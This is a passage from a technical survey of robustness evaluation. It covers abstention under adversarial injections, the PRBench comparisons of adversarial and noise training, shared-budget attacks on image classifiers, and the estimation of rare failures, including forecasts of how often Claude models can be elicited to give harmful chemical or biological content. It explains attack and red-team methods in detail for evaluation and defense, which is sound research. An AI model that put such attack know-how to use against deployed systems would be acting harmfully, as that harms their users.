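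Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improve this by tracking all values of $k$ at once with the weighted sum

$$\Theta_\beta=\sum_{k=0}^{d}\beta^k\rho_k.$$

The sum starts at no more than $(1+\beta)^d$ and never falls below 1, and each mistake reduces it by at least a quarter. The number of mistakes is therefore at most $d\log(1+\beta)/\log(4/3)$, however many inputs the attacker inserts. With $\beta=T$, the learner also makes at most two clean abstentions on average. For $d=10$ and a million rounds, the limit on mistakes is about 480, compared with about 1,400 for the earlier method.

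Goel and colleagues extend their guarantee to learners that don't see the correct label after abstaining. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) extends the model to noisy labels.

The problem is much harder when the learner doesn't know the clean distribution. Goel and colleagues found methods with a total error of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, but only for classes of VC dimension 1 and for axis-aligned rectangles. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that no learner can in general achieve a total error below order $\sqrt T$, even at VC dimension 1.

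In the proof, the attacker divides the stream into about $\sqrt T$ blocks, each with its own distribution. Only one block is clean, and the learner can't tell which, so each abstention has about a $1/\sqrt T$ chance of falling on a clean input. The attacker also arranges the labels so that, until the learner has seen a block's one informative input, any prediction has a similar chance of being wrong. Over $T$ rounds, the expected number of errors is on the order of $\sqrt T$ whatever the learner does. For a million rounds, that is about 1,000, up to a constant factor.

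*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class with finite VC dimension. The total error grows like $T^{3/4}$, ignoring other factors, against an attacker who fixes all inserted inputs in advance. Against the same attacker, Blanchard and colleagues achieve on the order of $T^\alpha$ mistakes and $dT^{1-\alpha}$ abstentions on clean inputs for any $0 \le \alpha < 1$, and prove that this trade-off is the best possible. Making a tenth as many mistakes therefore requires about ten times as many abstentions on clean inputs.

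An attacker who watches the learner's answers and adapts is harder to handle. Blanchard and colleagues prove guarantees against such an attacker only for classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers. For inputs with $p$ coordinates and $T$ rounds, their bound on mistakes includes a term of order $p^5\log^5T$. With ten coordinates and a million rounds, that term is about $5\times10^{10}$ before any constant factor, far more than the million predictions the learner makes.

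## Experiments that score the same image classifiers under several definitions

The definitions can give different results for a toy classifier. PRBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, examines how much the results for random and worst-case perturbations differ on the networks people train. It covers 229 networks, which they trained on seven image datasets using 13 training methods and ten architectures.

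They measured each network's accuracy without noise, its accuracy under four attacks, and its robustness to random noise. They measured robustness to noise in two ways, drawing 100 perturbations per image. The first is the average share of perturbations on which the prediction stays correct. The second is the share of images that meet a tolerance, such as errors on at most 1% of perturbations. Both exclude images that the network misclassifies without noise, whereas accuracy under attack is calculated over all test images.

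AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is the strictest of the four attacks. It is a fixed collection of attacks with no settings to tune. Some use the network's gradients, and others use only its outputs. An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it, so a defense that merely makes gradients useless should still do badly.

Three ResNet-18 networks were trained on CIFAR-10: one with ordinary training, one on images with uniform noise, and one on images perturbed by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD is an attack that repeatedly changes an image in the direction that raises the loss, bringing the change back within the allowed range after each step. The noise and the attacks could change each color value by up to 8/255, or about 0.03.

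| Training | Accuracy without perturbation | Average robustness to noise | Images within the 1% tolerance | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 89.82% | 0% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 94.90% | 0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.83% | 99.63% | 98.01% | 46.34% |

Adversarial training cut the average failure rate under noise from 2.36% to 0.37%, although it never used random noise. Noise training cut the rate to 0.88% but did not improve robustness to AutoAttack.

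High-dimensional geometry accounts for much of this, as it does when distances are Euclidean. If the boundary near an image is flat and all 3,072 color values matter equally, an attacker can move the image $\sqrt{3\times3072}=96$ standard deviations of the noise toward the boundary. If the boundary is three standard deviations away, noise causes an error about once in 740 draws, while the attacker needs 1/32 of the budget, or a quarter of a brightness step per color value.

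If a network classifies an image correctly under every perturbation within a limit, it also does so under all noise within that limit. But the PGD-trained network's noise scores are far higher than this guarantee alone would produce. At least 35.8% of all test images met the 1% tolerance on this network, but AutoAttack succeeded on them. On the noise-trained network, AutoAttack succeeded on every image that met the tolerance.

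Adversarial training has a larger advantage when the noise is stronger than anything in training. At a radius of 0.12, four times the training radius, the noise-trained network kept 70.5% of its correct predictions on average and the PGD-trained one kept 94.9%. With Laplace noise at the same radius, the PGD-trained network kept 91.3%, while a network trained on Laplace noise at the smaller radius kept 65.2%.

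### Which images count

Zhang and colleagues excluded misclassified images because a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer under noise isn't robust in any useful sense. They report that Robey and colleagues' code includes these images when it calculates the share within the tolerance. They call this a potential inconsistency and correct it in their own experiments.

That is a good reason to count such an image as a failure, but a weaker reason to drop it from the calculation. The published formula of Robey and colleagues already counts it as a failure, because it compares each prediction with the correct label. Zhang and colleagues quote in support a work that says the robustness of a misclassified image "should be 0". Scoring the image as 0 would lower the network's average, whereas excluding it leaves the average of the remaining images unchanged.

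The choice changes which network wins. Bungert and colleagues' corrected definition requires an image to be classified correctly without noise *and* to stay within the tolerance. Its value follows from the published figures, by multiplying accuracy without perturbation by the share within the tolerance. The same multiplication puts the average scores on the basis of all test images:

| Training | Average robustness, radius 0.03 | Within the 1% tolerance, radius 0.03 | Average robustness, radius 0.12 |
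|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 89.4% | 66.4% |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.5% | 82.2% | 79.5% |

At the training radius, the PGD-trained network is now the worst of the three, behind even the one with no robust training. It loses about 11 points of ordinary accuracy and gains much less in resistance to noise. At the larger radius, it is still clearly the best.

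The difference at the training radius is clearer in PRBench's results for a larger network, ViT-Large, a transformer with 307 million parameters. After noise training, 96.0% of all CIFAR-10 test images were classified correctly and met the 1% tolerance, compared with 86.5% after PGD training. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 0% after noise training and 43.1% after PGD training.

The benchmark's overfitting figures also seem to include misclassified images. Zhang and colleagues report that the PGD-trained ResNet-18 is 11.4 percentage points less robust to noise on test images than on training images. If the test score were the 99.63% in their main results, the training score would be an impossible 111%, so the gap must come from a different denominator. If all images are counted, the training score would be about 95%.

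Reporting the tolerance scores to two decimal places also overstates their precision. With 100 draws, an image passes at the 1% tolerance if at most one draw causes an error, so an image with a true error rate of 2% still passes about 40% of the time.

### Is separate training for noise necessary?

From these results, Zhang and colleagues propose what they call a bold hypothesis that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at probabilistic robustness, because strong adversarial training already provides most of that robustness. They add that current adversarial training still reduces accuracy and overfits.

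The hypothesis is reasonable for a system that must resist attackers as well as noise, or that will face much stronger noise than its developers planned for. It is doubtful for a camera with well-understood noise and no attacker, where training on noise gives more correct answers and takes 3 seconds per pass through the data instead of 30. The type of noise also matters. A ResNet-18 trained on Gaussian noise has 93.3% accuracy on clean images and would score 79.6% at radius 0.12 on the all-images basis, as high as the PGD-trained network.

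Zhang and colleagues also combine their measurements into a single score, and adversarial training ranks highest when every metric has equal weight. They acknowledge that different applications call for different weights. A single score isn't enough to choose between a network that fails under every attack and one that misclassifies an extra 10% of ordinary images.

The CVaR method of Robey and colleagues is a more elaborate form of noise training that draws 20 perturbations per image and emphasizes the worst of them. On the same CIFAR-10 task, it had 89.91% clean accuracy and 98.67% average robustness, and 92.56% of correctly classified images met the 1% tolerance. Training with plain uniform noise, using one perturbation per image, scored higher on all three measures and was about 20 times as fast.

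Other methods use an attack to improve probabilistic robustness. One is AT-PR, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*. Ordinary adversarial training uses a perturbation that causes a high loss, even if it is an isolated error that random noise would almost never produce. AT-PR runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the error surrounded by the largest region of other errors, which should remove more of the errors that noise could produce. In experiments with 38 models, they reported larger gains in probabilistic robustness from AT-PR than from worst-case training.

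PRBench, which shares several authors with that work, shows a small advantage on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Accuracy without perturbation | Average robustness to noise | Images within the 1% tolerance | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 98.01% | 46.34% | 30 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 99.68% | 98.24% | 44.01% | 160 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 99.63% | 98.14% | 44.77% | 27 |

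AT-PR improves on PGD mainly in ordinary accuracy. When all images are counted, 84.8% meet the tolerance with AT-PR and 82.2% with PGD. But KL-PGD reaches 85.9% in about a sixth of AT-PR's training time. Zhang and colleagues built KL-PGD as a diagnostic variant that trains in the usual way on the perturbation that most changes the network's output probabilities. These results support the claim that AT-PR strikes a better balance than PGD, but they don't show that finding the largest region of errors is worth the extra training time.

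A newer method starts from a bound on the probability of an error. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, considered two distributions over images. One is a Gaussian $P$ around the original image. The other, $V$, gives more probability to images with a high loss, in proportion to $e^{c\ell}$ for some constant $c>0$. Adversarial examples lie where the two overlap, so the method tries to push them apart. The theorem bounds the probability of an error under $P$ by

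$$\frac{\log Z-H(P)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,V)}{\gamma},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes $V$ a probability distribution, $H(P)$ is the entropy of $P$, $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, and $\gamma$ is the smallest value of $c\ell$ at any error.

The bound is simpler than it looks. By definition, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,V)=-H(P)-c\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\log Z$. Substituting this cancels everything in the numerator except $c\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]$, and therefore

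$$\Pr_P[\text{error}]\;\le\;\frac{\text{average loss under noise}}{\text{smallest loss at any error}}.$$

A misclassified input has a cross-entropy loss of at least $\log 2\approx0.69$. By Markov's inequality, an average loss of 0.05 under noise guarantees an error rate of at most 7.2%.

Improving the bound for a given $\gamma$ means reducing the average loss under Gaussian noise, which is also the aim of ordinary noise training. But this method estimates that average by sampling adversarial examples, and corrects for their unusually high losses by giving each a weight proportional to $e^{-c\ell}$. With $c=1$, two examples with losses of 0.5 and 3 get weights of 92% and 8%, whereas ordinary adversarial training would weight them equally.

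Zhang and colleagues report that the method consistently improves probabilistic robustness and that adding the weights to PGD training can also improve it. They intend the weights to stop a network from concentrating on the worst attacks, which is a reason for caution for anyone who faces such attacks. As the number of samples grows, the method's training gradient approaches the gradient of the average loss under noise, and minimizing that loss left the ResNet-18 in PRBench with no accuracy under AutoAttack. Training with a few adversarial samples per image may give quite different results, but a better score under noise isn't enough to show that it does.

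### Scores from weak attacks

The CVaR network's results also show that the choice of attack matters as much as the definition. Zhang and colleagues measured its accuracy at 41.79% under ten steps of PGD and 33.45% under twenty, but 0% under a 20-step version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. Someone who ran only 20-step PGD would have concluded that about a third of the test images were safe. The PGD-trained network's accuracy varied much less, from 50.86% under ten steps of PGD to 46.34% under AutoAttack.

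Uesato and colleagues described this problem in 2018. When developers train and test against one attack, they use its success rate as a substitute for adversarial risk. A network can lower that rate by making its errors harder for the attack to find without removing them. Uesato's team called such a network "obscured" to the adversary. Their attacks, some of which need no gradients, reduced the accuracy of several published defenses to near zero.

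### An attack with a shared budget

Few researchers had examined the same difficulty for distributional attackers. Bai and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that even researchers who had derived defenses from Wasserstein DRO tested them with pointwise attacks. Such a test can't show that a defense resists an attacker who moves some images farther in exchange for moving others less.

They built an attack that could make those exchanges and ran it on networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust image classifiers with AutoAttack scores. At each of its 50 steps, the attack measures how quickly each test image's loss rises as the image changes, and moves the images with the steepest rise farthest. It then rescales the perturbations if their root mean square size exceeds the budget.

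The attack's success depended on the loss it followed. These are average accuracies on CIFAR-10, with the size of a change measured either by the largest change to any color value ($\ell_\infty$) or by Euclidean length ($\ell_2$):

| Attack | $\ell_\infty$, budget 8/255 | $\ell_2$, budget 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, AutoAttack | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| Shared budget, cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
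| Shared budget, DLR loss | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| Shared budget, rectified DLR loss | 45.46% | 61.69% |

An attacker with a shared budget is at least as strong as a pointwise one, so the strongest shared-budget attack would leave accuracy no higher than AutoAttack's 57.66%. The searches that gave 61.32% and 79.00% must therefore have missed successful attacks.

The DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss is computed from the network's raw scores for the labels. For a correctly classified image, it is minus the correct label's lead over the runner-up, divided by the correct label's lead over the third-highest label. If the three highest scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the correct label scores 5, the loss is $-(5-3)/(5-1)=-0.5$. The loss reaches zero when another label ties with the correct one, and it can keep rising once the image is misclassified. As with cross-entropy, an attacker who maximizes this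 loss under a budget shared across images therefore wastes some of that budget on images that are already misclassified.

The rectified loss stays at zero once an image is misclassified. This change alone lowered the measured accuracy from 79.00% to 45.46% for $\ell_\infty$. Without it, the procedure looks distributional, but the loss gives the attacker no benefit from the shared budget.

The drop of about 12 points from AutoAttack's figure, and about 14 for $\ell_2$, has two causes that the comparison doesn't separate. The networks may be especially vulnerable to uneven perturbations, because most of their developers prepared them for pointwise attacks. The shared-budget attacker is also stronger by definition at the same numerical budget, so it would have an advantage even if the developers had prepared for it.

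The results for individual networks are more informative, because the ranking changes. Among the $\ell_\infty$ networks that Bai and colleagues list, one by Wang and colleagues (2023) has the highest pointwise accuracy, 70.69%, but falls to 55.17% under the shared budget. One by Gowal and colleagues (2021) is fourth in pointwise accuracy at 66.11% but falls only to 59.34%, the highest accuracy under the shared budget. Another, by Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), falls from 66.58% to 47.97%. It leads the Gowal network by about half a point on the usual leaderboard but trails it by more than 11 points against this attacker.

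Even the rectified attack gives only an upper bound on accuracy. Bai and colleagues checked it on 1,000 ImageNet images that a network classified correctly. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack to search for the smallest successful perturbation of each image, and set the shared budget to the root mean square of those sizes. Together, these perturbations fit within the budget, so an attack could make the network fail on all 1,000 images. The rectified attack succeeded on 934 and missed the other 66. It took about 50 minutes, compared with four and a half hours for the image-by-image search, though on different hardware.

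### Training against a shared budget

In 2025, Bai and colleagues turned the attack into a training method. They began with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds the loss on the original images to a penalty for changes in the network's output under attack. They then let the attacker share its budget across images. The attacker uses the rectified loss, which is flat on images the network gets wrong, to avoid wasting movement on them. The network trains on cross-entropy instead so that it can still learn from those images.

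A shared budget is hard to use in training because networks learn from small batches, while the best allocation depends on the whole training set. Before each batch, the method uses a random tenth of the training images to estimate how fast losses rise under perturbation. It then gives the batch a larger or smaller budget depending on how its images compare with that sample. Bai and colleagues tested this batch-by-batch attack on the five networks below and found it weaker than the full shared-budget attack but stronger than a pointwise one.

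They took five networks from RobustBench that already resisted pointwise attacks and trained each for up to 20 more passes through the original CIFAR-10 images. The first two networks below had previously trained only on those images. Gowal's had also trained on other photographs, and the last two on 20 million synthetic images.

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Pointwise attack | Shared-budget attack |
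|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES (2019) | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| Chen and Lee (2024) | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| Gowal (2020) | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| Cui (2023) | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
| Wang (2023) | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

Accuracy against the shared budget rose for every network, by 5.4 points on average. Pointwise robustness stayed only roughly the same. The two networks without extra data gained 2 or 3 points, and the other three lost between 1.4 and 3. Bai and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the small original dataset may undo some of the benefit of the larger datasets. Training from scratch against both kinds of attacker might avoid this, but they left that for future work because of the computation it would need.

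All these scores come from 20-step attacks. Before fine-tuning, the TRADES network has a pointwise score of 57.05%, about 4 points above its AutoAttack score of 53.08%. This gap exceeds the reported pointwise gain of nearly 3 points, so the gain might disappear under a stronger attack. The shared-budget gains of 7.5 and 9.7 points for the first two networks are harder to dismiss. However, each network was trained against an attack similar to the one used to test it, a situation Uesato and colleagues warned about.

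### What a test set leaves out about attackers

In all of these experiments, the attacker receives its starting images from a standard test set. An attacker who can choose the image needs only one that the classifier gets wrong under attack, and the PGD-trained ResNet-18 has a robust accuracy below 50%. Raising robust accuracy from 46% to 49% may therefore make no difference to this attacker.

The shared-budget attack also assumes an unusually well-informed attacker, who has the network's weights and all the test images with their correct labels before deciding how much to change each one. Someone sending images to a live system might have to commit to one before seeing the next, which the attack cannot model. Nobody has shown that real attackers can trade a barely visible change to one image for a conspicuous change to another.

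AutoAttack combines attacks that use gradients with attacks that only query the network, and counts an image as broken if either kind works. A robust accuracy of 0% therefore doesn't show how many queries an outsider who can't see the weights would need, or whether the system would block the outsider's account first.

PRBench applies the same four attacks to every network. This makes the comparison fair, but a determined attacker would design an adaptive attack against the particular defense, which could lower the measured robust accuracies of the newer methods. The attacker might also ignore the limit on color changes and rotate the picture, cover part of it or send an ordinary photograph that the network misclassifies.

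## Estimating failures too rare for ordinary testing

PRBench tests each image with 100 random perturbations, which is too few to measure a failure rate far below 1%. If a system's true failure rate is $p$, it passes $n$ independent random tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. This probability is 5% when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n,$$

so $n$ tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$. An image that survives all 100 perturbations could still fail on nearly 3% of them. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million tests without a single failure.

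Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a self-driving car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving, so its cars are worth deploying only if they have less than one such accident in that distance. By the $3/n$ rule, the company would have to drive 300 million miles without an at-fault accident to show this, and the result would apply only to the roads and software it had tested.

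### Multilevel splitting

A tester can reach much smaller probabilities by measuring them in stages. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, do this with adaptive multilevel splitting, whose basic idea dates from a 1951 paper on particle transmission. The method needs a score $s(x)$ that rises as an input gets closer to failure and reaches zero when it fails. For an image classifier, $s$ can be the network's highest output for any other label minus its output for the original label. The procedure is:

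1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations of the input and calculate the score of each.
2. Set a level that 10% of the samples reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 samples again. Move each copy through up to 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level. The acceptance rule for the steps keeps the samples representative of random perturbations that reach the level.
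4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches zero.

With levels $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K=0$ and $L_0=-\infty$, the failure probability is the product of the shares that survive each round:

$$\Pr[s(x)\ge0]=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr\big[s(x)\ge L_k\mid s(x)\ge L_{k-1}\big].$$

If 10% of samples survive each of six rounds and 30% of the samples in the seventh are failures, the estimate is $0.1^6\times0.3=3\times10^{-7}$. Estimating a failure probability of $10^{-20}$ takes about 20 rounds, whereas ordinary sampling would need about $10^{20}$ draws to produce one failure.

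Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 properties but not the other 328. Splitting found a violation of all 172 and gave an estimate of zero for the other 328. Ordinary sampling with 10 billion inputs per property missed eight of the 172 and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for a typical splitting run.

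It is harder to check whether the estimated probabilities are right. Webb and colleagues compared them with estimates from ordinary sampling for properties that the network violates more than about three times in 10 million inputs. The estimates agreed closely when each round kept 10% of the samples, but keeping more introduced some bias. They also agreed on image classifiers, including one with about two million parameters, wherever failures were common enough for ordinary sampling to measure.

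For rarer failures, the evidence for the estimates is that repeated runs gave nearly the same answer and that the estimates stabilized as the number of random steps grew. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because all the runs could miss the same small region of failures if the inputs around it have low scores.

If there are no failures, the level never reaches zero and the procedure never ends. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it when the running estimate falls below a floor, and report zero. In one experiment the floor was $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$. A positive estimate comes with an input that fails, so it proves that failures exist. If the estimate is zero, failures may still exist with a probability below the floor, or even above it, since the running estimate can be too low.

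An attacker may still be able to cause a failure when the estimated failure probability is correctly reported as zero. For the earlier image, Gaussian noise causes an error with probability $2\times10^{-169}$, so an accurate splitting run would return zero, but an attacker can always change the label. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than the share of failures when there is an effective adversary.

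### Random and learned search for an agent's failures

Splitting relies on a score that measures progress toward failure. Uesato and colleagues studied reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, in a setting where each test run shows only whether the agent failed. One agent drove a simulated car around randomly generated tracks and failed if the car hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated human body that started in a random standing pose, and failed if the body fell.

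To find failures efficiently, the search uses a network trained to predict them from the starting conditions. The final agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network was trained on records from earlier in each agent's training, when the agent failed far more often. The search draws a batch of random starting conditions, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails.

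| Number of test runs | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, learned search | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, learned predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The search figures are medians over five agents. The estimation figures are the number of runs needed to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. For the humanoid, a tester would need about 330,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing one failure, which is more runs than the agent's entire training used. Random testing took 77 hours on average to find a failure, while learned search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

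Replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training typically found a humanoid failure after about 10,000 runs. For one agent it found none, because the agent had learned to handle those situations but still failed in others.

Finding a failure quickly does not show how often failures occur, since the search deliberately picks hard cases. Importance sampling corrects for this. If situation $x$ occurs with probability $P(x)$ in normal use and the tester chooses it with probability $Q(x)$, the estimated failure rate is

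$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average if $Q$ gives some probability to every situation in which the agent can fail.

In any one evaluation, however, the estimate is likely to be too low if the predictor overlooks a type of failure. Suppose two kinds of starting position each occur once in 1,000 runs and cause a failure 10% of the time, so the true failure rate is 0.02%. The predictor recognizes only one kind, so the tester uses that kind in half of the runs and the other in one run in a million. In an evaluation of 10,000 runs, the tester will almost certainly see no failures of the overlooked kind and will report about 0.01%, half the true rate. About one evaluation in 1,000 will include such a failure, which has a weight of $0.001/10^{-6}=1{,}000$ and raises the estimate to about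 10%. These rare high estimates bring the average over many evaluations up to the true rate.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the danger, which makes it less likely to overlook failures. They also suggest running random tests alongside those the predictor selects, which at most doubles the amount of testing. However, the method assumes that the weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures, so it could miss a kind of failure that appears only late in training.

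### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the same problem in language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of random text, such as hexadecimal characters or English words. For each combination, they estimated how often the model ranked a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion.

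Each estimation method could run the model $2^{16}$ times, or about 65,000. To get reference values for the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran it on $2^{32}$ random inputs, or about 4.3 billion. An output with probability $10^{-9}$ would still appear only about four times, so the reference values for the rarest outputs are noisy.

Two of the methods use importance sampling and search for inputs that produce the target token. A third, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, does not need to find such an input. It records the model's internal state on 65,000 ordinary inputs, splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines every first part with every second part. This gives about 4.3 billion synthetic states, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the token. The calculation assumes the two parts are independent, but being uncorrelated does not guarantee this.

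Importance sampling gave the best estimates in these experiments, but Wu and Hilton want methods that need no search. They illustrate why with a model that computes the cryptographic hash function SHA-256. Finding an input that gives a chosen 256-bit output is infeasible, but the output's probability is easy to estimate at about $2^{-256}$ by treating the outputs as random. An estimate that needs no failing inputs might also let developers use training to reduce risks that no search can find, whereas reducing an importance-sampling estimate by training on the failures it finds is ordinary adversarial training.

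In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied a version of multilevel splitting to the same benchmark, moving through the model's internal states instead of its inputs. They found that the importance-sampling methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities to adjust such estimates before scoring them, but a tester would not normally have those probabilities.

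The best method depends on how serious each kind of error is. Wu and Hilton's loss function gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. Under penalties like these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition beats splitting because it tends to overestimate. When both errors are about equally serious, splitting does better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. But splitting samples from a fitted distribution of internal states, and Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tail.

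The failures that worry developers, such as a full set of instructions for a weapon, are much longer than a single token. Splitting could in principle handle longer outputs by keeping the partial responses most likely to end in failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that the ideal score for a partial response is its probability of ending in failure, which before the first token is the number the tester wants to estimate. An approximate score can still help. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shift the sampling budget toward more promising partial responses, and report more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling on small and large models.

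### Forecasting the worst query

A developer who has tested only a thousand queries may also want to know how bad the worst of a million will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts with the elicitation probability $p(x)$, the probability that one sampled response to query $x$ shows the unwanted behavior. A model might refuse a query in testing but comply once in 10,000 attempts. These small probabilities help estimate risk even if the evaluation produces no failures.

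They convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. Let $Q(n)$ be the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, they assume a straight-line relation:

$$\log\frac1n=a\,Q(n)+b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad Q(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}.$$

The slope $a$ is negative because higher scores are rarer. (The paper prints the second formula with the sign of $b$ reversed.) They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend the line. If $p_n$ is the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds, this is the same as

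$$-\log p_n=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}.$$

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-5}$. The size of the exponent falls by a sixth, from 6 to 5, and under the formula it falls by another sixth each time the query becomes ten times rarer. The forecast elicitation probability is therefore $10^{-4.17}$ for the top query in 10,000 and $10^{-3.47}$, or about one in 3,000, for the top query in 100,000.

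Extreme value theory gives some support for the straight line. Under this theory, the highest values of many distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, partly by analogy with the way a language model's loss falls during training. Ten scores is a small sample for fitting a line, and the evaluation may not reach far enough into the tail for the pattern to hold.

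To test the forecasts, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each query, they measured the probability that each of four Claude models would give a particular harmful sentence in response. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method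 that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. The forecasts had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, although these probabilities were larger, which left less room for error on that scale. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

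The total risk matters as well as the risk from the worst query, because small risks add up over many queries. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Forecasts of this total risk made from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

All of these tests extrapolate by at most about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion would require six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but they could not check this because measuring the true risk would require generating the billion queries.

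Later work has extended the approach without settling this question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate each query's risk, then forecasts the worst risk among new queries. Its forecasts were reliable on a random 30/70 split of 7,725 queries, but those queries consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions. If individual paraphrases were split at random, almost every question would have appeared on both sides. The set being forecast was also little more than twice the size of the set used to make the forecasts.

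*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) favors extrapolation over importance sampling and splitting for agents, because those two methods deliberately cause many failures during testing, which could be dangerous if the failures are severe. It trains agents so that testing them on a small set of tasks gives a good forecast of their worst case on a larger set.

### Ordinary use and deliberate search

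*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that searching for failures shows where a model fails but not how likely it is to fail in ordinary use. Simulating ordinary use gives an estimate of that probability, but the estimate becomes imprecise when failures are rare.

Failure rate and ease of attack can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose one model fails on one query in a million, in a pattern too irregular for anyone to predict. Another fails on one query in a trillion, always because of a short phrase that someone has posted online. With a billion ordinary queries a day, the first model fails about 1,000 times a day and the second about once every three years. But an attacker who has seen the phrase can make the second model fail on every attempt.

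A measured failure rate applies only to a similar mix of queries. If no query becomes more than $k$ times as common, the rate can rise by at most a factor of $k$, as with the noise distributions earlier. But an attacker who repeats the phrase can make it a trillion times as common.

Forecasts based on extreme values also hold only for queries similar to those used to fit them. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on how the queries are generated as well as on the model being tested. In one example from Jones and colleagues, queries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher worst-case risk than those written by Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the risk rose faster as the number of queries grew. A forecast fitted to Haiku's queries would therefore have been too low for someone using Sonnet's. An attacker who adjusts each query after reading the last response departs even further from the method's assumption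 that queries are drawn at random. Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts against changes in the query distribution or adaptive attackers, and they name both as open problems.

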